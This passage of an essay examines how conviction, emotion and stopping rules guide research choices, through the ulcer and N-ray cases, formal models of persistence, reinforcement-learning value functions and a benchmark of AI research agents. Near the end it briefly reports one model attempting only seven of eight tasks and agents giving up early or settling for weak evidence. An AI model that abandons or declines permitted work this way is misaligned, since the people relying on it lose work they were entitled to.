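Support from other scientists doesn't explain why Marshall was right and Blondlot was wrong. Blondlot had his 30 confirming papers within a year, while Marshall had few allies after three years. Marshall also explained away some bad results, as Blondlot did. He and Warren carried on after months of failed cultures, and he blamed his failures with rats and pigs on the animals.

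The main difference is that Marshall tested his own excuse. If the animals were the problem, the bacteria should still infect a person, so he checked whether they did. Blondlot's laboratory had excuses too, but it was Wood, a sceptical visitor, who tested one of them. If Wood's eyes were too weak to see the effect, people with trained eyes should have been able to tell when his hand was in the way, and they couldn't. If the observers were too tired to locate the prism, they should have managed it after a rest, but Wood's letter doesn't mention anyone offering to try again.

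Marshall had also designed his test so that he would find the result hard to dismiss. Someone else took the samples, and even a person who doubted his theory could see the bacteria under a microscope. The N-ray observers, by contrast, had to judge tiny changes in brightness while knowing what they were supposed to see. Marshall told the Australian Academy of Science that if nothing had happened after he drank the culture, two years of work would have been wasted and "I would probably be wrong".

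He said this three years after winning the Nobel prize, though. If his samples had been clear, he might have decided that he was unusually resistant and looked for another volunteer. Two cases chosen with hindsight also can't establish a general rule. But an observer could have noticed these differences in 1904 and 1984, without knowing who would turn out to be right.

### Polanyi's case for commitment

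Abandoning a theory whenever a result contradicts it would be a mistake. In his 1946 lecture *Science and Reality*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gives examples of scientists who were right not to do so. Chemists kept the periodic table even though argon and potassium are in the wrong order by atomic weight. Einstein's theory that light comes in small packets survived for 20 years despite conflicting with the evidence that light spreads out like a wave. In Polanyi's own laboratory, results contradicted the laws of nature "at every hour", and he attributed them to experimental error. He knew that this might cause him to miss a discovery, but investigating every anomaly would have left him no time for anything else.

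Polanyi concludes that no explicit rule can tell a scientist when to give up a theory, so she has to use personal judgement. He thinks this judgement requires emotion, because someone who didn't care passionately about the outcome would never find a good problem, let alone keep working on it through months of failure. He also recognises that the same passion tempts scientists to ignore awkward evidence. In his view, a scientist repeatedly has intuitions that her critical caution makes her doubt, and she has to decide by conscience which to follow.

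Polanyi makes a good case that scientists need some commitment. But conscience is not much of a safeguard, since nothing in Wood's letter suggests that Blondlot was insincere. Polanyi's judgement failed him in the same lecture, where he compares scientific intuition to extrasensory perception, which he treats as established by the psychologist J. B. Rhine's experiments. He also thinks a discoverer must sense at every step that she is getting closer. Metcalfe's warmth ratings are some evidence against this, at least for insight puzzles.

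### When to stop

A simple calculation shows how much conviction can cost. Suppose the biologist is working on a line of research that costs her 1 unit a month. If the line is workable, it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding in any month, and success pays 20. If it isn't workable, it never succeeds. When she believes with probability p that the line is workable, the expected value of another month is

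0.2 × p × 20 − 1 = 4p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. Each failed month lowers p, so if one month isn't worthwhile, no later month will be. She should therefore stop as soon as p falls below 0.25.

A workable line fails in 80 per cent of months and an unworkable one fails in all of them, so each failure multiplies the odds that the line is workable by 0.8:

odds after n failures = starting odds × 0.8ⁿ

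A probability of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, or about 0.333. If she starts at p = 0.5, her odds are 1. They fall to 0.410 after four failures and 0.328 after five, so she stops at the fifth. If she starts at p = 0.9, her odds are 9. They fall to 0.396 after 14 failures and 0.317 after 15, so she stops at the fifteenth.

Now suppose that 0.5 was the correct starting belief. If she plans to stop after N failures, her expected gain is

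0.5 × 15 × (1 − 0.8ᴺ) − 0.5 × N

If the line is workable, she succeeds within N months with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ and receives 20. Her months of work cost 5 × (1 − 0.8ᴺ) on average, which leaves 15 × (1 − 0.8ᴺ). If the line is unworkable, she wastes all N months. With the two cases equally likely, stopping after five failures gives her an average of 5.04 − 2.5, or about 2.5. Stopping after 15 gives her 7.24 − 7.5, or about −0.3, so her overconfidence makes the project worse than not starting.

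Too little confidence also reduces her expected gain, as it would for an AI agent that gives up early. If she starts with a confidence of 0.3, she stops after two failures and can expect to gain only 1.7. High confidence is a mistake only if it is unjustified. If a confidence of 0.9 was correct, she could expect to gain about 11.5 by stopping after 15 failures, compared with 8.6 by stopping after five.

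A discovery may be worth much more to other people than to the person who makes it. If success is worth 100 to the community, another month is worth 20p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19 (0.053). If p starts at 0.5, the odds are 0.055 after 13 failures and 0.044 after 14, so the community would want her to stop after 14 failures.

| She stops after | Expected gain if success is worth 20 | Expected gain if success is worth 100 |
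|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 2.5 | 29.4 |
| 14 failures | 0.2 | 38.4 |
| 15 failures | −0.3 | 38.3 |

Overconfidence hurts the researcher but is almost ideal for the community, which loses 9 units when a well-calibrated researcher stops too soon. This result depends on the numbers. If the researcher could do other work worth 5 units a month to the community, the best stopping point would go back to five failures.

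In this calculation, even the overconfident researcher counts every failure as evidence against her idea. Someone who starts at 0.5 but blames every other failure on her equipment will take ten months to stop instead of five. If she blames all of them on her equipment, she will never stop. Marshall and Warren were right to discount their early failures, because cultures that the technician threw out after two days gave almost no evidence about whether the bacteria would grow. Persisting well depends largely on judging how informative a failure is, and frustration would help with that only if it responded more to informative failures than to tedious ones.

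### What a community gains from stubborn members

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can benefit from a "stubborn minority" even when that minority is being unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept defending continental drift and turned out to be right. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended the mistaken theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, probably for longer than he should have. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that somebody gave each theory every chance.

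To show why, he imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule by one of two methods. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the last. If there are N chemists and only one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the more promising method is

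(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and the methods have p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3. The formula gives 5.9, so six chemists should use the better method and four the worse one. Their combined chance of success is 63 per cent. If every chemist chooses the method that looks better, the chance is only 48 per cent, so four people who irrationally prefer the worse method would help the group.

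But the group doesn't need anyone to be irrational. Kitcher also considers chemists who only want to win a prize. Each chemist compares the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people using it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive. With the numbers above, seven chemists end up on the better method and three on the other, which gives the group a 62 per cent chance of success, nearly as good as the ideal split.

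Stubbornness also helps only when the right number of people are stubborn about the less popular option. If all ten chemists are convinced that the better method will work, their conviction makes things worse. Kitcher also assumes that everyone knows the methods' prospects and can recognise a correct answer. That last assumption failed for N-rays, because the researchers who reported them had the wrong answer and thought it was correct.

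The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled scientists who choose between two methods without knowing how likely each is to succeed. In each round, every scientist tries the method that currently looks better to her, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Her initial belief works like a set of imaginary earlier trials. If she starts with two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures for a method, and then sees two successes in 12 real trials, her estimate of its success rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If she starts with 200 of each, the same results lower it only to 49 per cent.

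When open-minded scientists share all their results, a run of unlucky ones can make everyone abandon the better method, and they may never discover the mistake because nobody is still testing it. In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared fewer results did better because some members didn't see the unlucky ones and kept testing the method. Strong initial beliefs had a similar effect, and when those beliefs were very strong, the groups that shared everything did best. But scientists who had very strong beliefs and also shared little often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Strong beliefs therefore helped as long as the scientists who held them eventually received enough evidence to change their minds.

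The methods in these simulations succeeded 50 and 49.9 per cent of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. When one method is clearly better, a group has less need for members who resist the early evidence. Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between people's beliefs and their network of contacts as quite complex, with only a few general lessons.

Zollman used ulcers as his historical example. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, and on the usual account this persuaded everyone to drop the bacterial theory. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Researchers had apparently already lost interest in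 the theory, so the case doesn't show a community sharing one misleading result too widely. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples may be hard to find.

Marshall and Warren first wanted to identify a new bacterium, and Marshall thought of the link to ulcers only after seeing their patients' results. His conviction helped him defend a theory that new evidence had suggested to him, so he isn't a good example of a stubborn minority keeping an old theory alive either.

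### Scientists who just missed a grant

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied what happens to scientists who continue after a setback. They compared junior scientists whose applications for a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 scored just below or just above the funding threshold. The 623 near misses and 561 near winners were statistically indistinguishable beforehand on ten measures, including earlier publications and citations. Most of the near winners then received grants, which averaged $1.3 million over five years.

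Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near misses and near winners published similar numbers of papers over the next ten years. Surprisingly, although the near misses had less money, more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the near winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years.

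The obvious problem is selection. A near miss gave a scientist about a 12.6 per cent chance of leaving the NIH system for good. If the weaker scientists left, those who remained would look better even if rejection hadn't improved anyone's work.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing near winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, to raise the near winners' average as much as they reasonably could. The near misses still did better. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, unless rejection made some talented people stay who would otherwise have left.

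The study is still weak evidence that conviction helps scientists succeed. Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or "grit" may explain the improvement, but they couldn't measure either. They compared rejected scientists who stayed with funded scientists who stayed, so their results can't show that the people who left would have done well by staying. A scientist can also stay in research while dropping the idea that reviewers rejected. The rejected scientists showed some tendency to move into fashionable topics, although this didn't explain their advantage.

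Narrowly missing out on a grant is also very little evidence against an idea. NIH reviewers' scores barely distinguish between good proposals, so an applicant who falls just short has little reason to change her mind about her project. She could carry on with calibrated beliefs and no stubbornness. A failed experiment that would probably have succeeded if her idea were right is a much better reason to stop.

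### Working on an idea without believing it

A researcher may not need conviction if she can pursue an idea without believing it. Philosophers distinguish between accepting a theory as true and judging it worth pursuing. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer apply this distinction to ulcer research in the 1950s. According to Radomski and colleagues' summary, they argue that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing after Palmer's study because it had open lines of inquiry and answers to the main objections. For example, other researchers had already pointed out that Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for detecting this kind of bacteria. A doctor in 1955 could have thought the theory probably false and still had good reason to try a different stain.

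The philosopher Will Fleisher calls a related attitude "endorsement". A scientist who endorses a theory commits to defending and developing it in her research, but doesn't have to believe it. On Fleisher's account, she can have good reasons to do this that aren't evidence that the theory is true, such as the benefit to her field of having someone work on it. Endorsement would let a stubborn minority in a research community keep working on a theory without holding unreasonable beliefs.

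Kitcher doubted that a similar solution would work for a researcher thinking only of her own search for truth. If a theory is probably false, he argues, working on it will probably lead her to more falsehoods, so pursuing it makes sense only if she sees herself as part of a group. The stopping calculation suggests that he is too pessimistic. The biologist should give her line another month even if she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is unworkable, because success would be worth much more than a month of work. This reasoning doesn't require her to hold a false belief or care about her community. If her community rewarded her with the full 100 that a success was worth, she would carry on until her fourteenth failure, even with perfectly calibrated beliefs.

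A more serious objection is that people may not be able to work hard for long on something they think will probably fail. That would fit Tuckett and Nikolic's account of fund managers and Polanyi's view of passion. If so, calibrated beliefs can make success less likely by reducing effort. Suppose that doubt makes the biologist work half-heartedly, so that a workable line has only a 0.1 chance of succeeding each month. Another month is then worth 2p − 1, which is positive only if her belief is above 0.5. If she starts at 0.5, her expected gain from the project is zero. A colleague who wrongly starts at 0.7 but works at full effort will stop after nine failures and has an expected gain of about 2.0.

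So moderate overconfidence could do more good than harm if it made people work harder. But the 0.1 is an invented figure, and the evidence from Marshall, Blondlot and the grant applicants doesn't show how much effort people lose when they doubt an idea. The loss probably varies a lot. Some people enjoy testing unlikely ideas, and a researcher can be excited by a question without being convinced of any particular answer. She can also adopt the useful part of Marshall's approach by deciding before an experiment which result would make her stop.

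## What work would an affect-like signal do, and could something else do it?

Philosophers and psychologists have credited affect with at least five jobs in inquiry: cutting down the options, marking what is relevant, tracking progress, triggering a change of approach and sustaining effort. A rule or a computer program might do some of these jobs as well as a feeling does, and others badly or not at all. For example, if a biologist writes down before an experiment which result would make her stop, she can use that rule to make a decision she might otherwise leave to frustration.

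### Cutting down an endless search

Suppose the biologist can think of ten things to do about her odd reading, each with ten possible results, each suggesting ten further experiments, and so on. If she looks six levels ahead, she has a million paths to consider. If a quick feeling lets her keep only two branches at each level, she has 64. But if that feeling leads her to keep the best branch nine times in ten, the best path survives all six levels only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

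The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in 1987 that emotions do this sort of pruning. People know at once that snowshoes aren't made of snow and that alligators don't wear alligator shoes, without going through everything they know about snow and alligators. To exclude irrelevant knowledge by reasoning alone, they would have to retrieve and check each item, which is the work they need to avoid. *Reason, Emotion, and the Context Distinction* (Kochan, 2015) quotes de Sousa's answer that emotions help by "adjusting salience among objects of attention, lines of inquiry" and patterns of inference. His argument applies directly to research judgement because it covers lines of inquiry.

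De Sousa called this difficulty the philosophers' frame problem, after a technical puzzle in AI about how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, considers the technical puzzle solved but the problem of detecting relevance still open. Dylan Evans thinks the comparison with AI is misleading, and restates the difficulty as a search problem about when to stop listing the possible consequences of an action. In Evans's version, emotions provide a search strategy for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for accepting or rejecting what is found.

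Majeed explains in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?* that Evans treats the argument as an account of what emotions do, not a definition of emotion, and thinks one can assess it only alongside a specific theory of what emotions are. Without such a theory, someone could call anything that shortens a search an emotion, and the claim that searching requires emotion would be true by definition.

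Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, points out that Evans doesn't explain how emotions determine which branch to explore first. "Start with the most exciting option" works only if the biologist can feel excited about an option before considering its consequences. She can if she has met similar options before. This seriously limits the rule in research, where the most valuable options are often the least familiar.

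Ransom's main objection is that feelings depend on context. A knife is useful in a kitchen but frightening in a stranger's hand, so a person has to recognise the situation before the right feeling can arise. The same odd reading might thrill the biologist during an experiment but annoy her during calibration. Ransom concludes that emotions, as one rule of thumb among several, can help people choose what to do once they have recognised the situation, but that people can't use emotions to identify the situation.

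De Sousa suggested that emotions save time by temporarily ignoring most of what a person knows, much as a visual illusion persists after the person learns it is an illusion. Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* argues that emotions don't need to ignore this knowledge. A feeling can draw on background knowledge and still quickly make some options stand out. This partly answers Ransom, because such a feeling can take context into account. But something else must then supply the knowledge of the context, so emotion doesn't find what is relevant on its own.

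Ransom also notes that Damasio's patients, who supposedly couldn't use emotional signals, solved moral, social and practical problems in the laboratory and showed no deficit in theoretical reasoning. This suggests that the biologist may not need emotion to interpret a result. She may still need it to choose a project, because that is a decision about how to spend her own month, and the patients made bad decisions about their own lives. The patients were also given the laboratory problems already formulated, just as they were given the four decks in the card game.

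### Tracking progress and changing course

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and turns on the heating if there is a gap. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier think that people pursue goals in a similar way. On Carver and Scheier's theory, a second process monitors how quickly the gap is closing, and its output is affect. A person feels good or bad according to whether this difference is positive or negative:

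actual rate of progress − rate the person considers acceptable

Suppose that every fortnight the biologist rules out one explanation of her reading. She will be frustrated if she expected to rule out one a week and pleased if she expected one a month, although the project is going equally well in both cases. Her feeling therefore partly reflects her own standards.

Some evidence links progress and feeling. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2016) describes two studies that each asked people about their progress and feelings repeatedly for two weeks. Perceived progress went with better moods, but both were self-reported, so a good mood might have made people's progress seem faster.

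*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* predicts that positive affect leads to "coasting", because someone who is ahead of schedule can ease off and attend to another goal. If that is right, excitement about a project may not be what keeps a researcher working on it.

In Carver and Scheier's theory, frustration at slow progress leads people to try harder, but enough doubt about success makes them give up. The biologist therefore needs to estimate her chances of success as well as sense that things are going badly. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions* describes evidence that bad feelings can make people either more controlled or more impulsive, and *Explaining the self‐regulatory role of affect in identity theory* cites studies linking them to procrastination and reduced effort.

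The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed in 1967 that emotions act as interrupts, stopping one activity so that a more urgent one can begin. Frustration could interrupt a researcher stuck on a method, though it apparently didn't do so for Beveridge during his years of looking for the foot-rot microbe. But an interrupt only makes the researcher reconsider, and she still has to work out whether to change the method, the problem or nothing.

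### Thagard's case for emotion in science

In *The passionate scientist* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard draws on James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, and concludes that emotions are an essential part of scientific thinking, including when scientists justify hypotheses. Earlier philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap had accepted that emotions influence what scientists investigate, even in physics and mathematics, but had excluded them from justification. Research judgement is mostly about what to investigate, so the view that it depends on affect requires only the influence that Carnap had already accepted.

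Watson's story shows that he and Crick had strong feelings, but not that they would have chosen worse without them. The survey in Kozlov's *Scientific Experiments Beyond Surprise and Beauty* has a similar problem. The 61 experimental scientists surveyed, mostly at the University of Geneva, typically rated emotional intensity at 4 out of 5 for understanding results and 3 for processing data. New results most often brought curiosity and a sense of intellectual challenge, and often made the scientists want to act.

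Emotion seems to peak when a researcher has to decide what to do next, which is when a guiding signal would be most useful. But Kozlov didn't measure whether the scientists who felt more emotion went on to choose better experiments. Kozlov also cites an earlier study of a laboratory where no one thought emotion helped them gain knowledge, and they treated it as a danger to avoid.

In *Hot Thought*, Thagard argues that theories of how people ought to reason should take emotion's influence into account. That requires a way to separate useful feelings from harmful ones, but Kochan reports that Thagard knows of no psychological way to distinguish a scientist's reliable emotional evaluation from self-promotion. Kochan suggests looking at whether other scientists come to share the feeling. Agreement would help filter out one person's vanity, but many physicists shared Blondlot's enthusiasm for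 N-rays, which turned out not to exist.

### Value functions and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning makes the idea of an early signal about progress precise. A value function, V(s), estimates the total reward that a system can expect from a situation s onwards:

V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The average is over the ways things could go if the system keeps behaving as it does now. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps after r₁ is weighted about 37 per cent as heavily as r₁.

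After each step, the system can compare its old estimate with what it has just learned. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and r is the reward received in between. δ is positive when things are going better than predicted and negative when they are going worse. The system then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s) to make its next estimate more accurate.

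Suppose an automated researcher follows a path of 100 steps that earns a reward of 1 at the end if it works and nothing if it doesn't. With γ set to 1, V is simply the estimated chance of success, which starts at 0.4. Nothing unexpected happens for 19 steps, so every prediction error is zero. At step 20, a control experiment fails. In the system's experience, paths that reach this point succeed only 5 per cent of the time, so

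δ = 0 + 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35

A value function lets the system lower its estimate of the path at step 20 and stop, when it would otherwise get no signal until step 100. The system can also learn about its original decision to take the path, because a training method can apply the sum of the errors since then, −0.35, to that first step.

Suppose the control experiment fails on half of all paths, and the other half then have a 75 per cent chance of success. The average chance at the start is still 40 per cent. If the system drops the failing half at step 20, it uses an average of 60 steps per path instead of 100. The table shows the expected results for a budget of 1,000 steps.

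| What the system does | Paths started | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes every path | 10 | 4.0 |
| Drops the unpromising half at step 20 | 16.7 | 6.25 |
| Drops a random half at step 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |

An accurate early signal raises the number of successes by more than half, but a worthless one is worse than none, because it wastes the first 20 steps of some good paths.

V is like a hunch that a path is promising, while δ is more like disappointment or pleasant surprise. Affect in Carver and Scheier's theory resembles δ more than V, since it also depends on a comparison with a standard. A 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues supports the resemblance. People rated their happiness while playing small gambling games, and their ratings depended less on their total winnings than on whether they had recently done better than expected. But the standard in Carver and Scheier's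 theory is what a person wants or finds acceptable, not what she predicts. A researcher with impossible standards could always be unhappy with a project, even if it was going exactly as she had predicted.

### Sutskever's suggestion

In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the machine-learning counterpart of emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He described a system that spends a thousand steps on a mathematical or programming idea before concluding that it is unpromising. A value function would let the system learn from that conclusion immediately, before it submits a final answer.

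As evidence about people, Sutskever cited a man he had read about who lost his emotions after "a stroke or an accident". The man spoke well and did fine on tests, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might mean that evolution had built emotions into the human value function in some important way. He also suggested that emotions are useful in many situations because they are simple, but that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, misleads people surrounded by food.

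The story resembles Damasio's cases, but some details differ. Elliot's brain damage came from a tumour and the surgery to remove it. In the best-known example of indecision in Damasio's 1994 book, *Descartes' Error*, a patient spent most of half an hour comparing two possible dates for an appointment, then readily accepted the one Damasio picked. Majeed takes this patient to be Elliot, but Damasio doesn't name him. The same patient had recently driven safely over ice because, unlike other drivers, he didn't panic and brake, so his lack of emotion had also helped him.

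In the Iowa Gambling Task, such patients seemed to lack only the physical response before drawing a card, so it also goes too far to say that they feel nothing. This fits Sutskever's analogy fairly well, because they still reacted to the reward, r, but showed no sign of the prediction, V. But if the damage destroyed their ability to value options, as Rolls's theory implies, they don't show what happens to people who keep that ability but feel nothing.

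The analogy is too simple in other ways. A value function assigns one number to a situation that somebody has already described, whereas on de Sousa's account, emotions help determine which features of the situation people notice. One number also can't capture the differences between emotions with the same tone. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judge risks pessimistically and angry people judge them optimistically. Sutskever himself said that machine learning had no great analogy for emotion, and he later said more cautiously that emotions may "modulate" the human value function.

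Patel raised an objection from a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A system may struggle to learn how promising an unfinished line of reasoning is, because there are so many possible lines and because a programmer often tries a wrong idea before finding the right one. Sutskever replied that learning this might be difficult but that deep learning could do it. He may well be right about programming, where a system can attempt millions of problems and check the answers automatically. His claim is less certain for research, where few paths reach a clear result and some take years.

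Sutskever also said that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. The signal is still more than a convenience for a researcher with a fixed budget, because slower work means fewer successes, and in a large enough search it can mean none.

### Doing the jobs without a feeling

Game-playing programs narrow their options and track progress without any obvious feelings. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. The second network learned from 30 million positions taken from games with known winners.

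No one has 30 million finished research projects to learn from, and the existing records mostly leave out failures. A scientist also has to think of the possible experiments herself, whereas the rules of Go determine every legal move. A learned evaluator can rank the biologist's three projects if it has been trained on enough similar ones, but nobody has shown that it can reliably evaluate problems unlike any in its records.

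A novelty bonus helps a program find what deserves attention by giving it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliarity is often measured by how badly the program predicted what it would find. The bonus can keep a program exploring a video game in which points are rare. But when Yuri Burda and colleagues added a television showing random pictures to a virtual maze in 2018, agents with such a bonus took much longer to learn to get through it. They could not learn to predict the pictures, so they kept earning the bonus for watching them. A dirty instrument could distract an automated biologist in the same way, because its readings would stay unpredictable however long the biologist studied them.

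A novelty bonus also doesn't distinguish relevant surprises from irrelevant ones. Language models are much better at judging relevance in general. They interpret "snowshoes" and "alligator shoes" correctly, although no programmer listed the relevant facts. This shows that a system can learn relevance from text, but it may still rely on a functional analogue of emotion to do so, since researchers have found emotion vectors inside such models.

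To decide when to change course, researchers can use stopping rules, such as the biologist's rule of quitting after five failures. Machine-learning researchers use a rule called successive halving to choose settings for training a model. They might train 16 versions for one hour each, then the best eight for another two hours each, the best four for another four, and so on until one is left. If the last version gets a final 16 hours, this takes 80 hours of computing, compared with 496 hours for training all 16 versions as long as the last one.

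Successive halving works when early results predict later ones and all the versions can be compared on one score. Research projects often meet neither condition. Marshall and Warren had no bacterial cultures after eight months, so this rule would probably have eliminated their project early. A stopping rule based on probabilities is more flexible, but someone must still supply the starting probability and judge how informative each failure is. People often rely on feeling for both.

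The nearest substitute for conviction is a rule that favours options with few trials. One such rule, called UCB1, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

average reward so far + √(2 × ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of trials, ln N is its natural logarithm, and n is the number of trials of this option. Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 50 trials and option B has averaged 0.4 over five. A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.67, so the rule chooses B again despite its lower average. It stops choosing B only when further trials make the bad results more convincing. Like the strong initial beliefs of Zollman's scientists, the rule prevents a few unlucky results from ending the search, but it does not require a false belief.

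UCB1 assumes that a system can try the same option many times and that the odds stay the same. The biologist can repeat an experiment, but she can't choose the same research problem 50 times and average the results. The rule also provides no motivation. An ordinary program doesn't need any, because it runs until it reaches an instruction to stop. It's less clear whether an agent built on a language model needs motivation, because it can decide that a task is hopeless. Its developers can set a minimum budget for each task, but then they have to know which tasks deserve a large one.

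### Does a good chooser need an affect-like signal?

AlphaGo is evidence for the functional claim that any good decision-maker with limited resources needs a quick evaluation that comes without reasons. Its value network's estimate is an affect-like signal because it sums up a whole position in one number, without reasons. The program uses this estimate in place of a human player's feeling about the position, which might provide the same kind of signal.

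Computers can play chess at the highest level without a hunch-like signal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions using about 8,000 features that its designers had built in, such as the safety of the king. An engineer could trace any score to the features that produced it, which made it less like a hunch. The scoring was crude, but Deep Blue made up for that by examining about 200 million positions a second. Programmers tried for decades to write equally useful scoring rules for Go, but no program built that way reached professional level.

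Deep Blue needed no hunches during a game, although a defender of the functional claim might reply that its designers used their own to decide which features to include. Because the rules of chess don't change, the designers could choose features in advance that would stay relevant. An automated researcher will meet situations that its designers didn't foresee, so it would need some way to decide for itself what to put on its score sheet.

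Choosing a research problem looks more like Go than chess, because no written set of criteria, including Alon's two axes, settles the choice. The functional claim is therefore probably true of choosing problems, at least for now, because a researcher with limited time has no known alternative to relying on some unexplained evaluation. It is false of narrower decisions, such as when to stop training one version of a model, where explicit rules work well. Even when a researcher needs such a signal, it can be inaccurate and lead to worse choices, as the random signal in the table did.

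### Does the signal have to be felt?

The case for the feeling claim is much weaker. AlphaGo has no body, yet its evaluations guided it to better moves than a human champion's. Unless AlphaGo has feelings, its success shows that a good evaluation doesn't have to be felt. The people with pure autonomic failure played the Iowa Gambling Task well, which is evidence against the bodily version of the claim in humans too.

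One argument on the other side could draw on Majeed's account, in which emotions draw attention to things by feeling good or bad, which makes the things themselves seem good or bad. This plausibly describes how people come to notice what matters. But it doesn't show that a signal must feel bad to turn a system away from a path, because a prediction error of −0.35 can do that in a program.

In people, feeling is hardest to replace as a source of effort. The biologist might trust a colleague's "7 out of 10" completely and still be unable to spend a year on a project that bores her. She would then have good reason to choose another project, but her boredom would not suggest that a program would fail at the same work.

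## How well do AI systems choose research directions and experiments?

Nobody has deliberately built emotions into today's language models, so the quality of their research choices is some evidence about whether choosing well requires built-in emotions. In 2026 several groups measured those choices, mostly in machine learning, where experiments are quick and a computer can often score the results. The best model now designs experiments for a fixed problem more efficiently than human experts. Models are worse at ranking their own ideas before trying them, and agents that work alone on an open question tend to settle for weak evidence or give up too early. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

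### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

In TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, the model acts as a researcher who isn't allowed to write code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Every participant uses the same coding agent, so differences in the results should come mostly from how well each one chooses and interprets experiments.

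The eight real tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts clean text in all nine languages. The researcher can filter out junk, repeat text from the scarcer languages or change the order of the documents, but has only 40 hours of GPU time, so most combinations will go untested.

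Twenty models, released between 2023 and 2026, attempted each task six times. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budget, after spending 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

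The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs

Both times are for reaching the worse of the two final scores. If the expert finishes on 80 points after 40 hours and the model passes 80 after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours on a score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

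The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore needed less than half the experts' GPU time on average, though its true advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it would attempt, but its interval started at 0.76, so it may be no better than the experts.

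The comparison slightly favours people, because it uses the best human attempt at each task but the model's average one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

### Faster progress, similar results

The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

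Both trends can be right, because progress on a task like this usually slows down as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.95 has a multiplier of 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A slightly better model that reaches 1 after 20 hours, and then stops improving, has a multiplier of 2. The second model's multiplier is four times the first's, but its final score is only about 5 per cent higher. So a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 produces results 2.3 times as good as an expert's.

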